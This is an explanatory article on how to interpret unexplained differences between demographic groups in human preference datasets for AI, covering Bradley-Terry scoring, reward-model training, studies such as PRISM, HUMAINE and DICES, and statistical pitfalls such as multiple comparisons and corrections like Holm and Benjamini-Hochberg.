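# Interpreting unexplained subgroup differences in human preference data for AI

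## What is an unexplained subgroup difference?

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements about what an AI system wrote or decided. Developers use such datasets to compare and train models, because people find it much easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a rule for good answers. Some datasets also record the judges' age, country, religion or politics. Comparing judgements across these groups often reveals differences. Older people may rank chatbots in a different order from younger ones. People in different countries may disagree about which lives a self-driving car should spare, as they did in the Moral Machine, an online experiment on crash dilemmas.

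A subgroup difference is a gap in preference data between one group of people and others. Sometimes researchers predicted the gap and can explain it. Often they didn't and can't, and a developer then has to decide whether it arose by chance, is a side effect of how the data was produced, or reflects something that people in the group actually want.

### How judgements become scores

In a typical set-up, a person types a question, reads two answers from unnamed models and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes variants such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, a score from 1 to 5 for a single answer, and a thumbs up or down. Much of this detail is lost before training. Some early projects, for example, collected eight grades of preference and then reduced each one to a win or loss. The winning answer is only the one the person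 preferred of the two, so it may be poor or even incorrect.

Datasets vary a lot in what else they record. Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the data it shares with researchers include the prompt, the vote and the pair of models. In 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, but an outsider couldn't use the listed data to compare older voters with younger ones. Smaller projects record more about their participants. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a project called HUMAINE that recorded age, ethnicity and politics.

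To rank models, an analyst has to turn a pile of wins and losses into one number per model. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives A a score a and B a score b, and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If the scores are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

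The formula has terms for A and B but none for the person judging, so it assumes that everybody shares a single scale of quality. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) points out that when two people vote differently on the same pair, this model treats their disagreement as noise around a ranking they agree on.

Training uses the same formula. Developers turn a language model into a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. For each pair in the dataset, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model currently gives to the human's actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 if that probability is about 88%, and 2.13 if it is about 12%. The program makes many small adjustments to reduce these penalties, after which the reward model tends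 to give higher scores to the answers people chose. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now one of several training stages, and AI systems supply some of the preferences that people used to give. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert also lists whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal as one of the field's open questions.

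### Why the mix of people matters

Suppose two groups compare the same pair of answers. In one group 70% prefer answer A, and in the other 40% do. If the A-leaning group makes up 60% of the sample, A wins with 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% of the votes. If it makes up only 20%, A loses with 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A's Bradley-Terry lead over B falls from +0.32 to −0.16, and the two answers tie when the A-leaning group is a third of the sample. Collecting more votes from the same mix would make the estimate more precise, but the result would still depend on the mix.

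In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) express the pooled preference as a sum of group preferences, each weighted by how often that group gives feedback. They prove that a single reward model must miss a distinctive group's preferences by some minimum amount, which grows as the group's share of the feedback shrinks.

The reward model cannot correct for any of this because it receives the prompt and the answer but not the identity of the judge. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They show that standard training then ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives, across everyone who voted. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather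 read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the richer users slightly, but the poorer ones lose information they needed to see how they could afford college.

A model can predict the overall figure correctly and still be wrong about the groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose some option. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still predicts the overall 50% perfectly.

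Subgroup differences can't be inferred from the pooled figure either. A 58% vote for A could come from groups at 70% and 40%, or from annotators who all slightly prefer A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that two-way comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that annotators would have to rank three or more answers at a time. Recording annotators' age or country partly solves the problem, but only for differences that follow the recorded attributes.

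### Strength, direction and disagreement

Two groups differ in strength of preference when both favour A but to different degrees, such as when 70% of one group and 55% of the other choose A. They differ in direction when one favours A and the other favours B, such as when 70% and 40% choose A. Medical statisticians have long made this distinction. They call a difference in strength a quantitative interaction and a difference in direction a qualitative interaction, terms that *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* sets out. For example, the drug tamoxifen helps patients with either of two types of early breast cancer but helps those with one type more, which is a quantitative interaction.

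When a developer is choosing between two answers, A and B, the winner can depend on who is recruited only if there is a reversal, meaning that some groups prefer A and others prefer B. If every group prefers A, then A wins in any mix of people, and the mix changes only the margin. Reversals are harder to establish than differences in strength. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* discusses LEADER, a drug trial in several regions in which American patients seemed to respond differently from the rest. The test for a difference in strength gave a p-value of 0.049, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The test for a reversal gave 0.40, which is no evidence of one, but such tests have so little power that they could easily miss a real reversal.

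The strength of a preference is also hard to infer from vote shares. When 70% of a group's votes go to A, perhaps 70% of its members firmly prefer A, or perhaps every member wavers and picks A 70% of the time. Distinguishing the two requires repeated votes from the same person on the same question, which large datasets rarely have. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 data held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

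Finally, groups can differ in how much their members disagree with one another, even when their averages match. On a five-point scale, a group in which everyone gives a 3 has the same mean as a group split evenly between 1s and 5s. When a group is that divided, its average describes few of its members. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement within groups among 104 people who had all judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. On its agreement scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Latine women scored 0.238 among themselves and Asian women 0.073. The Asian women agreed more with everyone else (0.134) than with each other, which suggests that some other grouping mattered more to their answers. This finding is fragile, because there were only nine Asian women and the result is statistically significant only before correction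 for the number of groups compared.

### Unexplained, unexpected, insignificant

A subgroup difference is unexplained when nobody predicted it and nobody has tested what causes it.

"Unexplained" is narrower than "unexpected". A difference that surprised people is still unexpected after a follow-up study finds its cause, but it is no longer unexplained. Whether researchers expected a difference does provide some evidence about whether it is real. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, calls subgroup differences far more convincing when researchers postulated them beforehand. It treats unanticipated ones as more likely to be chance findings, and so as hypotheses for the next study.

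A subgroup difference remains unexplained until someone tests the proposed explanation against alternatives, however plausible that explanation is. In HUMAINE, older participants declared more ties than younger ones, and Petrova and colleagues suggest that the age groups may have different ideas of what AI is for. They may well be right, but they did not test that idea against alternatives, such as the possibility that older participants raised topics on which the models were equally good.

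A difference is statistically insignificant when chance alone would fairly often produce a gap that large. A significant difference can still be completely unexplained, because a small p-value is evidence against chance but doesn't help identify which other cause is responsible. It's also easy to judge significance from the wrong comparison. A 55% majority for A is statistically significant in a group of 1,000 people but not in a group of 100. An analyst who concluded that "only the larger group prefers A" would be reporting a difference between two groups that prefer A at the same rate. Testing the gap between the groups directly avoids this mistake, which *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* also warns against in nutrition research.

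### Five readings of one gap

If A and B in the earlier example are two chatbots, and the 70% comes from people under 35 and the 40% from people over 55, the difference could mean five things.

- Chance. With 20 people in each group the gap is 14 votes against 8. Luck would produce a gap at least that wide in roughly one comparison out of twelve, even if the two age groups thought exactly alike, and a study that checks dozens of groups will meet a few of these.
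- Who took part. People over 55 who sign up for online rating tasks may be unlike other people over 55. The gap would then be true of the participants and false of the age groups they stand for.
- What was asked. Where people choose their own topics, the groups may have judged different material. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might be weak. Men would then mark GPT-4 down without wanting anything different from a chatbot.
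- A real difference with another cause. The two groups do prefer different chatbots, but age isn't the reason. Perhaps the younger participants use chatbots every day and have got used to A's style, in which case a 60-year-old who does the same would side with them. Age and country labels show whose views an analyst is measuring; as Wu and Bodhwani stress, they don't explain why any particular person holds a view.
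- A real difference in values. Younger and older people want different things, say brevity as against thoroughness, and would go on wanting them after an analyst had matched the groups for experience, topic and whatever else seemed relevant.

If chance, recruitment or the question produced the gap, it is an artifact, and a developer who trains on it teaches the model something false about what the groups want. If experience with chatbots produced it, the gap is real, but age is the wrong thing to respond to. The distinction between a hidden cause and a difference in values is not sharp, because values have causes too, and upbringing or religion could count as either. More than one of these explanations can also be true at once. In a 30-point gap, 20 points might come from topic choice and 10 from something that people over 55 do want.

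## What subgroup differences have preference datasets reported?

Researchers who record their judges' backgrounds have reported differences by region, age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Most wanted to show that the choice of judges changes the result, which only requires finding a difference. They rarely tested what caused it. Several offered an explanation, usually in a sentence or two of discussion, which readers can easily mistake for a finding.

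### Chatbot rankings by region

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and how they thought an AI should behave. Then 1,396 of them held a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived.

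Participants wrote the opening prompt of every conversation. Up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words, to limit the influence of length.

PRISM's second case study tests whether different people prefer different models. It uses only the opening prompts from the 1,246 participants who had equal numbers of all three kinds of conversation. One answer beats another if its rating is more than five points higher. Kirk and colleagues used these contests to rank the models with a method inspired by PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages. An imaginary counter starts on one model. At each step the program picks a challenger at random, and the counter moves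 to it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the fraction of time the counter spends on it in the long run. If there were only two models and one won 70% of their contests, the counter would spend 70% of its time on that model.

The researchers then recomputed the ranking separately for participants born in each region. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 dropped four places in the United States, llama-7b dropped seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b gained seven places in Africa. All three models are long out of date, so their exact ranks matter less now than whether the regional differences are real.

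The groups behind these moves differ greatly in size. PRISM had 338 participants born in the United States, 118 born in Africa and 60 born in Asia. These are upper limits, because the ranking left out about a sixth of participants. The regional labels are also much broader than the groups. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa. The 60 born in Asia came from 15 countries and territories, with no more than nine people from any one of them. Only 18 participants lived in Asia at the time (11 in Japan and 7 in South Korea), so at least 42 of the 60 had moved elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues also screened for fluent English. The "Asian" result is therefore mostly about English-speaking emigrants. For comparison, the survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) had 15,000 participants in just five countries.

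Kirk and colleagues also measured how much a ranking moves when only the individuals in the sample change. They drew 100 participants at random, recomputed the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. With samples of that size, the scores were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so two samples could easily favour different models. This is because 21 models make 210 possible pairs, and 100 people supply only about 14 contests per pair, compared with about 168 from the full set of participants. At the same rate, 60 people would supply about eight.

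This makes the Asian result hard to trust and the African result only slightly more reliable. The two seven-place moves come from the small groups and the four-place move from the large one, as one would expect if much of the movement were due to chance. The published chart also highlights each model's biggest climb and biggest fall, so these moves are the extremes of a large number of comparisons. Any model that moves seven places in a field of 21 must start in, finish in or pass through the middle of the table. Kirk and colleagues found that the middle ranks also shift when they change the scoring method or the margin that counts as a tie, whereas the top and bottom are fairly stable.

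The PRISM researchers offered no explanation for the regional moves. They did investigate another surprising result: OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of Arena), while some open models did better. The researchers read through contests between GPT-4 and a model called command, formed hypotheses about what people disliked, and tested them on about 30,000 responses. Refusals lowered a response's rating by about 9 points out of 100. Lists raised it by about 7 points, and every extra 100 characters raised it by nearly 3. Together, these features accounted for only about 6% of the variation in ratings.

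The same approach might help explain the regional results. If people born in Asia asked more questions that llama-7b refused, for instance, they would rank the model lower even if their preferences were the same as everyone else's. Anyone could check this in the released data, but the paper's regression has no term for region.

There is better evidence that individuals in PRISM disagree. In 40 cases, two or more people rated an identical answer to an identical prompt, and their ratings differed by 35 points on average. Eight people who typed "hello" and got the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?" gave it scores from 21 to 100. In 44 cases, one person rated the same answer twice, and the two ratings differed by only about 6 points on average, so imprecise use of the slider can't account for most of the disagreement. However, the cases are few, many are greetings, and they don't show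 that region or any other label is related to people's ratings.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later for *PRISM-X*, which tested whether people prefer a model trained on their own earlier ratings. That model did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. The returning participants compared four newer systems and none of the original 21, so the experiment can't confirm or refute the regional rankings.

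### Chatbot rankings by age

Petrova and colleagues restricted HUMAINE to the United States and Britain but recruited far more people, 23,404 in all, again through Prolific. They filled 22 groups, each defined by country plus an age band, an ethnicity or a political allegiance. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and for each of four qualities: task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety. The study covered 28 models, and the researchers reweighted the results to match census figures.

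Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The rest of the ranking varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues measured how far each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

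Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so a difference of 2.8 places means the age groups agreed far more than they disagreed. A shift in rank doesn't measure how strongly people's preferences differ. Below the top two, the models' estimated scores overlapped a good deal, and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. When scores are that close, a tiny difference in votes can move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues don't report how far the ranks would move between random groups of the same size, which would be the most useful comparison for the 2.8 figure. However, their statistical model pulls uncertain group estimates towards the average, which should remove some of the noise.

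The age result deserves more weight than PRISM's regional ones, partly because it went in the same direction in two countries. Among older people in both the United States and Britain, Magistral did worse and Gemini did better. Chance could produce the same pattern twice, but that is less likely than a single odd result. The pattern could still come from a shared artifact, because both countries' participants came from the same platform and the older people on it may be unusual in similar ways.

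The second finding is that older participants declared more ties. Participants aged 18 to 34 declared an overall tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and those 55 and over in 12.5%. The paper calls this a 29% rise in indecisiveness. The difference is fewer than three extra ties per hundred comparisons, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the dataset has roughly 24,000 comparisons. Ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. This is some evidence against the simplest artifact, which is that older participants press the tie button more regardless of the question.

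In the paper's discussion, Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger users have clearer expectations of a chatbot, potentially reflecting "different mental models of what AI should accomplish". The study didn't measure expectations or mental models. Participants had three buttons, and a person might press the middle one because both answers were excellent, because both were useless, or because they couldn't tell.

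Older participants may also have declared more ties because of how the study paired models. A program chose which two models each participant saw, favouring pairs whose outcome was most uncertain. It ran separately for each of the 22 groups, so older and younger participants may have judged different pairs. If the older groups saw more evenly matched pairs, they would have declared more ties even if they judged in the same way as the younger groups. The statistical model behind the rankings accounts for which models were paired, but a raw tie rate doesn't.

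Topic might matter too. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label every conversation by task, subject and difficulty. About 72% were requests for information, and the most common subject was health, at 13%. But they reported these figures only for the whole dataset, not by age, and they left topic out of the ranking model, which has terms for age, ethnicity and politics but nothing else about the person or the conversation. They acknowledge that gender, education and socioeconomic status are missing, and that they didn't control task difficulty. It should be possible to use the existing labels to check whether older and younger people still differ when both ask about health, for example. That would be a much better test of the mental-models idea than the tie rates.

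An appendix to the paper reports another unexplained difference, between the United States and Britain. The researchers checked whether combinations of labels, such as being both over 55 and a Republican, predicted tie rates beyond the effects of each label separately. In the United States, age and politics had nearly independent effects, and their combination accounted for 7% of the variation between groups. In Britain, it accounted for 35%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that this may be because Britain has many parties and America has two. They also mention that some British groups were tiny, and only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK. If the true tie rate were 12%, the standard error for that group would be about 6 percentage points, so a few such groups could produce a large apparent interaction by chance.

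All three authors work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants. Prolific supplies people for studies, so it benefits if AI developers conclude that they need carefully recruited samples. This calls for more care with the interpretation, especially the claim that developers who rely on "tech-savvy" feedback will end up excluding older people. It doesn't justify dismissing the measurements, and the authors released the data for others to check.

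*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a larger version of HUMAINE, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, but kept only 15 of the models so that each group would have enough comparisons. The smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs of those models. PRISM's random samples of 100 people had a similar number of votes per pair.

### Judgements of safety and tone

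PRISM and HUMAINE let people choose what to talk about, so two groups could disagree about a model because they had seen different answers from it. Other datasets avoid this by having everyone judge the same material.

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to study disagreement between raters. Most annotation projects collect three to five ratings per item, treat disagreement as error and settle it by majority vote. The DICES raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans each judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other concerns, and a single "yes" made the conversation count as unsafe for that rater. In the other part, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

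The main group finding, how much members of each ethnic group agreed with one another, depends on the measure. On a measure that corrects for chance, Latine raters agreed significantly more than the other groups. On two simpler measures, one of which is the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. These results are compatible because a group that leans heavily towards one answer can score high on a simple measure even if its members share no view of particular conversations. For example, if two people mark conversations without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time if each marks 90% safe, but 52% of the time if each marks 60% safe.

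The gap between safety experts and the crowd was larger and went mostly in one direction. Experts had also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of them. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The choice of raters clearly matters here, but the difference is between professionals and the public rather than between demographic groups.

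Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic labels as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. They didn't test this general explanation, and they say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and bad items. They also fitted a multilevel model of the demographic effects, but it can't make up for the missing measurements of experience.

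When cleaning the data, they removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These criteria are sensible, but comparing the published counts before and after shows that the filter removed 14 of 61 men and only 5 of 62 women. It removed six Black raters, five White, five Asian and three multiracial, but no Latine raters. The figures for Latine and Asian women that Prabhakaran and colleagues reported come from the remaining 104 raters. The men may really have been more careless, but comparing men's and women's answers in the cleaned data is still partly a comparison of who passed the filter. It would be worth rerunning the group results with the 19 included.

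Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, also kept the material constant. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, again through Prolific, and had each person rate five chatbot responses from a common pool of 1,761. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filters so that some would be objectionable. Participants scored each response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness.

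The analysis estimated the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, so that a difference between conservatives and liberals, for example, wouldn't just reflect their ages. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found them about 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. In the paper's summary of gender, age, politics and ethnicity across the five scales, 7 of the 20 combinations show a significant effect.

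Ali and colleagues used a type of regression that works in odds, so the natural reading of the 44% figure is that Black participants had 44% greater odds of giving a higher score than White participants. If half of White participants' ratings were above some point on the scale, about 59% of Black participants' ratings would be. That difference is substantial, but the two groups' ratings still overlap a lot. Agreement within each group was modest, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

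To explain the higher ratings from Black participants, Ali and colleagues point to other research suggesting that Black Americans often attend more closely to emotional nuance and cultural sensitivity when they use AI. They didn't measure this in their own participants, and it doesn't clearly predict higher ratings. People who attend more closely to emotional nuance might well give lower ratings to an unfiltered model's remarks about gender. Because the explanation could fit a gap in either direction, the higher ratings give it little support. The study does establish that the gap isn't due to Black and White participants having chosen different topics.

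*CompanionSim* (September 2026) describes a study in four countries of how people respond when a chatbot behaves like a companion. Its dataset comes closer to providing the measurements that HUMAINE lacked. Ratings tended to be lower among women, older people and those who used AI less often, and higher among people who considered themselves expert with AI or generally liked to adopt new technology. Because the study recorded both age and experience with AI, researchers can try to separate their effects.

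*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports similar preferences across groups. For the study, 550 raters read short scenarios and chose between two actions, one of which displayed a particular trait. Each scenario had ten raters, for about 23,000 judgements in total. The rate at which people chose the trait was consistent across nationalities, ages and genders, which the paper takes as a sign that these preferences are fairly stable. That may be right, but groups with similar overall rates can still disagree about individual scenarios. If one group chose the trait in 80% of answers to one scenario and 20% to another, and a second group did the reverse, both would average 50%. Reporting the result is still useful, because researchers have less reason to mention comparisons that found no difference, and the published differences therefore probably exaggerate how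 often groups disagree.

### How cautiously the results are reported

*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit warning about small groups, and its results most need one. The benchmark has 23,763 test questions built from the profiles of PRISM's participants. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one answer that fitted the person's stated preferences and one that didn't. Five models then answered the questions, and three AI judges decided whether each answer suited the person. The resulting percentages therefore describe how well models serve a profile according to other models, not what people chose.

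Depending on the model, between 83% and 95% of answers suited users born in Portugal, compared with 6% to 28% for Brazil, 0% to 6% for Honduras and 0% to 44% for Kenya. PRISM's tables show that it had only one participant born in each of Brazil, Honduras and Kenya. The percentages fit this, because they are all multiples of one eighteenth, and one person with six conversations and three questions per conversation would produce 18 questions. The Brazil figures therefore describe a single person, who was hard to please or whose profile confused the judges.

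Among East Asian users, every model scored 0% for those aged 65 and over, the widowed, and the divorced or separated, but between 94% and 100% for those with vocational education. PRISM had only 25 participants born in Japan, South Korea, China or Hong Kong, so some groups must have held very few people once Liang and colleagues split the region's users by age, education or marital status.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing such results as "diagnostic signals" and not conclusions about populations. They specifically say that the zero for older East Asians shouldn't count as an age effect. These caveats help, but the abstract omits them and reports "substantial geographic and demographic disparities". The paper also doesn't print the number of people beside each country's score, although a label such as "Brazil (1 person)" would make the warning almost unnecessary.

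Other papers use methods worth copying. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which introduces a dataset of judgements about AI-generated images, reports how many ratings each narrow demographic group gave per image. The dataset also includes 1,723 explanations, in raters' own words, of why an image might be harmful. These explanations don't prove what caused a difference, but they let an analyst check whether two groups objected to the same thing. *CompanionSim* corrects for the number of effects it tests. It reports that one effect, involving people who mainly use AI to find information, had a p-value of 0.01 but was no longer significant after the correction.

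The table sets out the main group results, with the number of people behind them where the sources make it possible to tell.

| Source | Who judged what | Group result | Explanation offered | Did they test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM | 1,396 people rated 21 models on their own prompts | llama-7b down 7 places in Asia (at most 60 people), mistral-7b up 7 in Africa (118), palm-2 down 4 in the US (338) | None for regions | Tested style and refusals, but not by region |
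| Petrova and colleagues, HUMAINE | 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models on their own topics | Ranks shift 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics, 1.3 by ethnicity; ties rise from 9.7% to 12.5% with age | Different "mental models" of AI | No |
| Aroyo and colleagues, DICES | 123 Americans (104 after filtering) judged the same 350 conversations | Agreement within ethnic groups differs, and the order depends on the measure | Differing social experience | No |
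| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated responses from a common pool | Differences by gender, age, politics and ethnicity in 7 of 20 combinations | For Black participants, closer attention to emotional nuance | No, cited other studies |
| Liang and colleagues, DiverValue-Bench | AI judges scored 5 models against PRISM profiles | Very low scores for Brazil, Honduras and Kenya (1 person each) | None; "diagnostic signals" | No |

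## Could the difference be chance?

If two groups have exactly the same preferences, a comparison at the usual 5% level still has a one-in-twenty chance of finding a "significant" difference. That risk is tolerable for one comparison, but an analyst with 20 groups can easily run 20 tests. If the tests are independent and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 60 tests the chance is about 95%, and on average three tests will give false findings.

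Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Real tests usually overlap, since the same person may count as a woman, a Republican and over 55. Overlap makes false findings cluster but doesn't reduce their expected number. HUMAINE's 22 groups, 28 models and five questions make 3,080 group scores. If an analyst tested each separately against the rest of the sample, about 154 would look unusual at the 5% level even if every group had identical preferences.

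### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning comes from ISIS-2, a medical trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. A randomly chosen half got aspirin for a month, and the rest got a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of vascular causes. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group also split the patients by star sign and reported in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988) that aspirin seemed to raise the odds of death by 9% among Geminis and Libras and to cut them by 28% among everyone else.

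The death counts appear in EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group. Among Geminis and Libras, 150 patients died on aspirin and 147 on the dummy tablet. Among the other signs the figures were 654 and 869. (The table prints 564 for the first of these, which doesn't match its own total.)

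Testing the difference between the two sets of patients directly is the right method, but it isn't enough here because the researchers presumably picked the most striking pair of star signs. On the published figures, the test gives a p-value of about 0.0025, which looks like strong evidence that aspirin works differently for Geminis and Libras. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so chance could produce a result this extreme in at least one pair up to about one time in six.

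The ISIS-2 group concluded that the best estimate of aspirin's effect on Geminis is its effect on all patients combined. They also found that results for two medical subgroups, diabetics and people with a previous heart attack, differed from the rest about as much as those for the star signs did. A doctor could easily think of reasons why aspirin might fail in either subgroup, which made a chance result look like a discovery. But among people with a previous heart attack, 38 of 1,454 on aspirin had another in hospital, compared with 66 of 1,483 on the dummy tablet.

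The lesson applies only partly to preference data. A drug that helps most people probably helps diabetics too, so the overall result is a good guide to the direction of the effect in each group. We have less assurance that older and younger people like the same chatbot. The overall ranking is a sensible starting point for a group about which little is known, but it is a less reliable guide than the overall effect of aspirin.

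### Choices made after seeing the data

An analyst can run many comparisons without noticing. According to EBCTCG, in an earlier trial, ISIS-1, the heart drug atenolol cut deaths in the first two days by 30% overall and by 71% among Leos, the only star sign with a significant result. When the researchers counted deaths among the same patients over the first week instead, only Scorpios benefited significantly.

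Analysts of preference data face many choices of this kind. They can move the boundary between "younger" and "older", drop ties or count them as half a win, combine small ethnic groups, or switch from the overall vote to the vote on trust. Someone who tries several versions and reports only the clearest result has run several tests, even if the paper describes only one. For this reason, Prabhakaran and colleagues limited how many combinations of labels they explored in GRASP.

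Choosing a vivid example has the same effect. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) opens with a DICES conversation in which a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Randomly shuffling the labels "Black" and "White" among these 48 people would produce a gap that large about one time in forty. But the raters judged 350 conversations, so chance alone should produce about nine such gaps. The main reason to believe this one is that anyone who knows American history could have predicted its direction from the conversation before seeing the votes, which isn't true of most of the differences in these datasets.

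Searching for the largest gap also makes gaps look bigger than they are. Suppose 20 groups all prefer answer A at the same true rate, and an analyst measures each group's rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates will typically be about 9 points above the true rate, and the lowest about 9 points below it. If the analyst compared those two groups, they would report a gap of about 18 points even though the true rates are the same.

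The significance threshold has a similar effect on differences that are real but small. If two groups truly differ by 3 points and the standard error is 5, only an estimate of about 10 points or more in either direction is significant. This happens about 9% of the time, and each time the published gap is more than three times the true one. In about one in eighteen of these cases, it also has the wrong sign. If a gap came to attention because it was large, a follow-up study will probably find a smaller one, which isn't necessarily a failure to replicate the original.

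### Correcting for the number of tests

An analyst who knows how many tests they ran can require stronger evidence from each. The table shows five imaginary groups, each tested against everyone else, and the highest p-value allowed under three common methods.

| Group | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
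| Rural | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Conservative | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Graduates | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Women | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, the first four groups differ significantly from the rest.

Bonferroni's method divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the five tests has a limit of 1%. This keeps the combined risk of a false positive to at most 5%, however much the tests overlap. Only the result for the over-55s meets the 1% limit.

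Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The limits can loosen because, if the first finding is correct, only the other four groups can still be false alarms. The over-55s and the rural group pass, but conservatives fail, so the procedure stops there.

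The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The analyst finds the last row where the p-value is within its limit, here the third, and reports that row and every row above it. With a cut-off of 0.024, five tests would produce at most 0.12 false findings on average, or 4% of the three findings, which is acceptable. Including graduates would raise the share to 5.6%. The rural group would still pass with a p-value of 0.022, above its own limit, because a lower row qualifies. The procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate for independent tests and for some kinds of overlapping ones.

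The choice of method depends on how the developer will use the results. A developer who is choosing groups to study again can tolerate a few false leads, so Benjamini-Hochberg is a reasonable choice. Holm's method is better if the developer plans to change a model's behaviour for one particular group, because the finding for that group could be wrong even if most of the findings on the list are right. None of the methods can correct for tests that the analyst ran but forgot to count.

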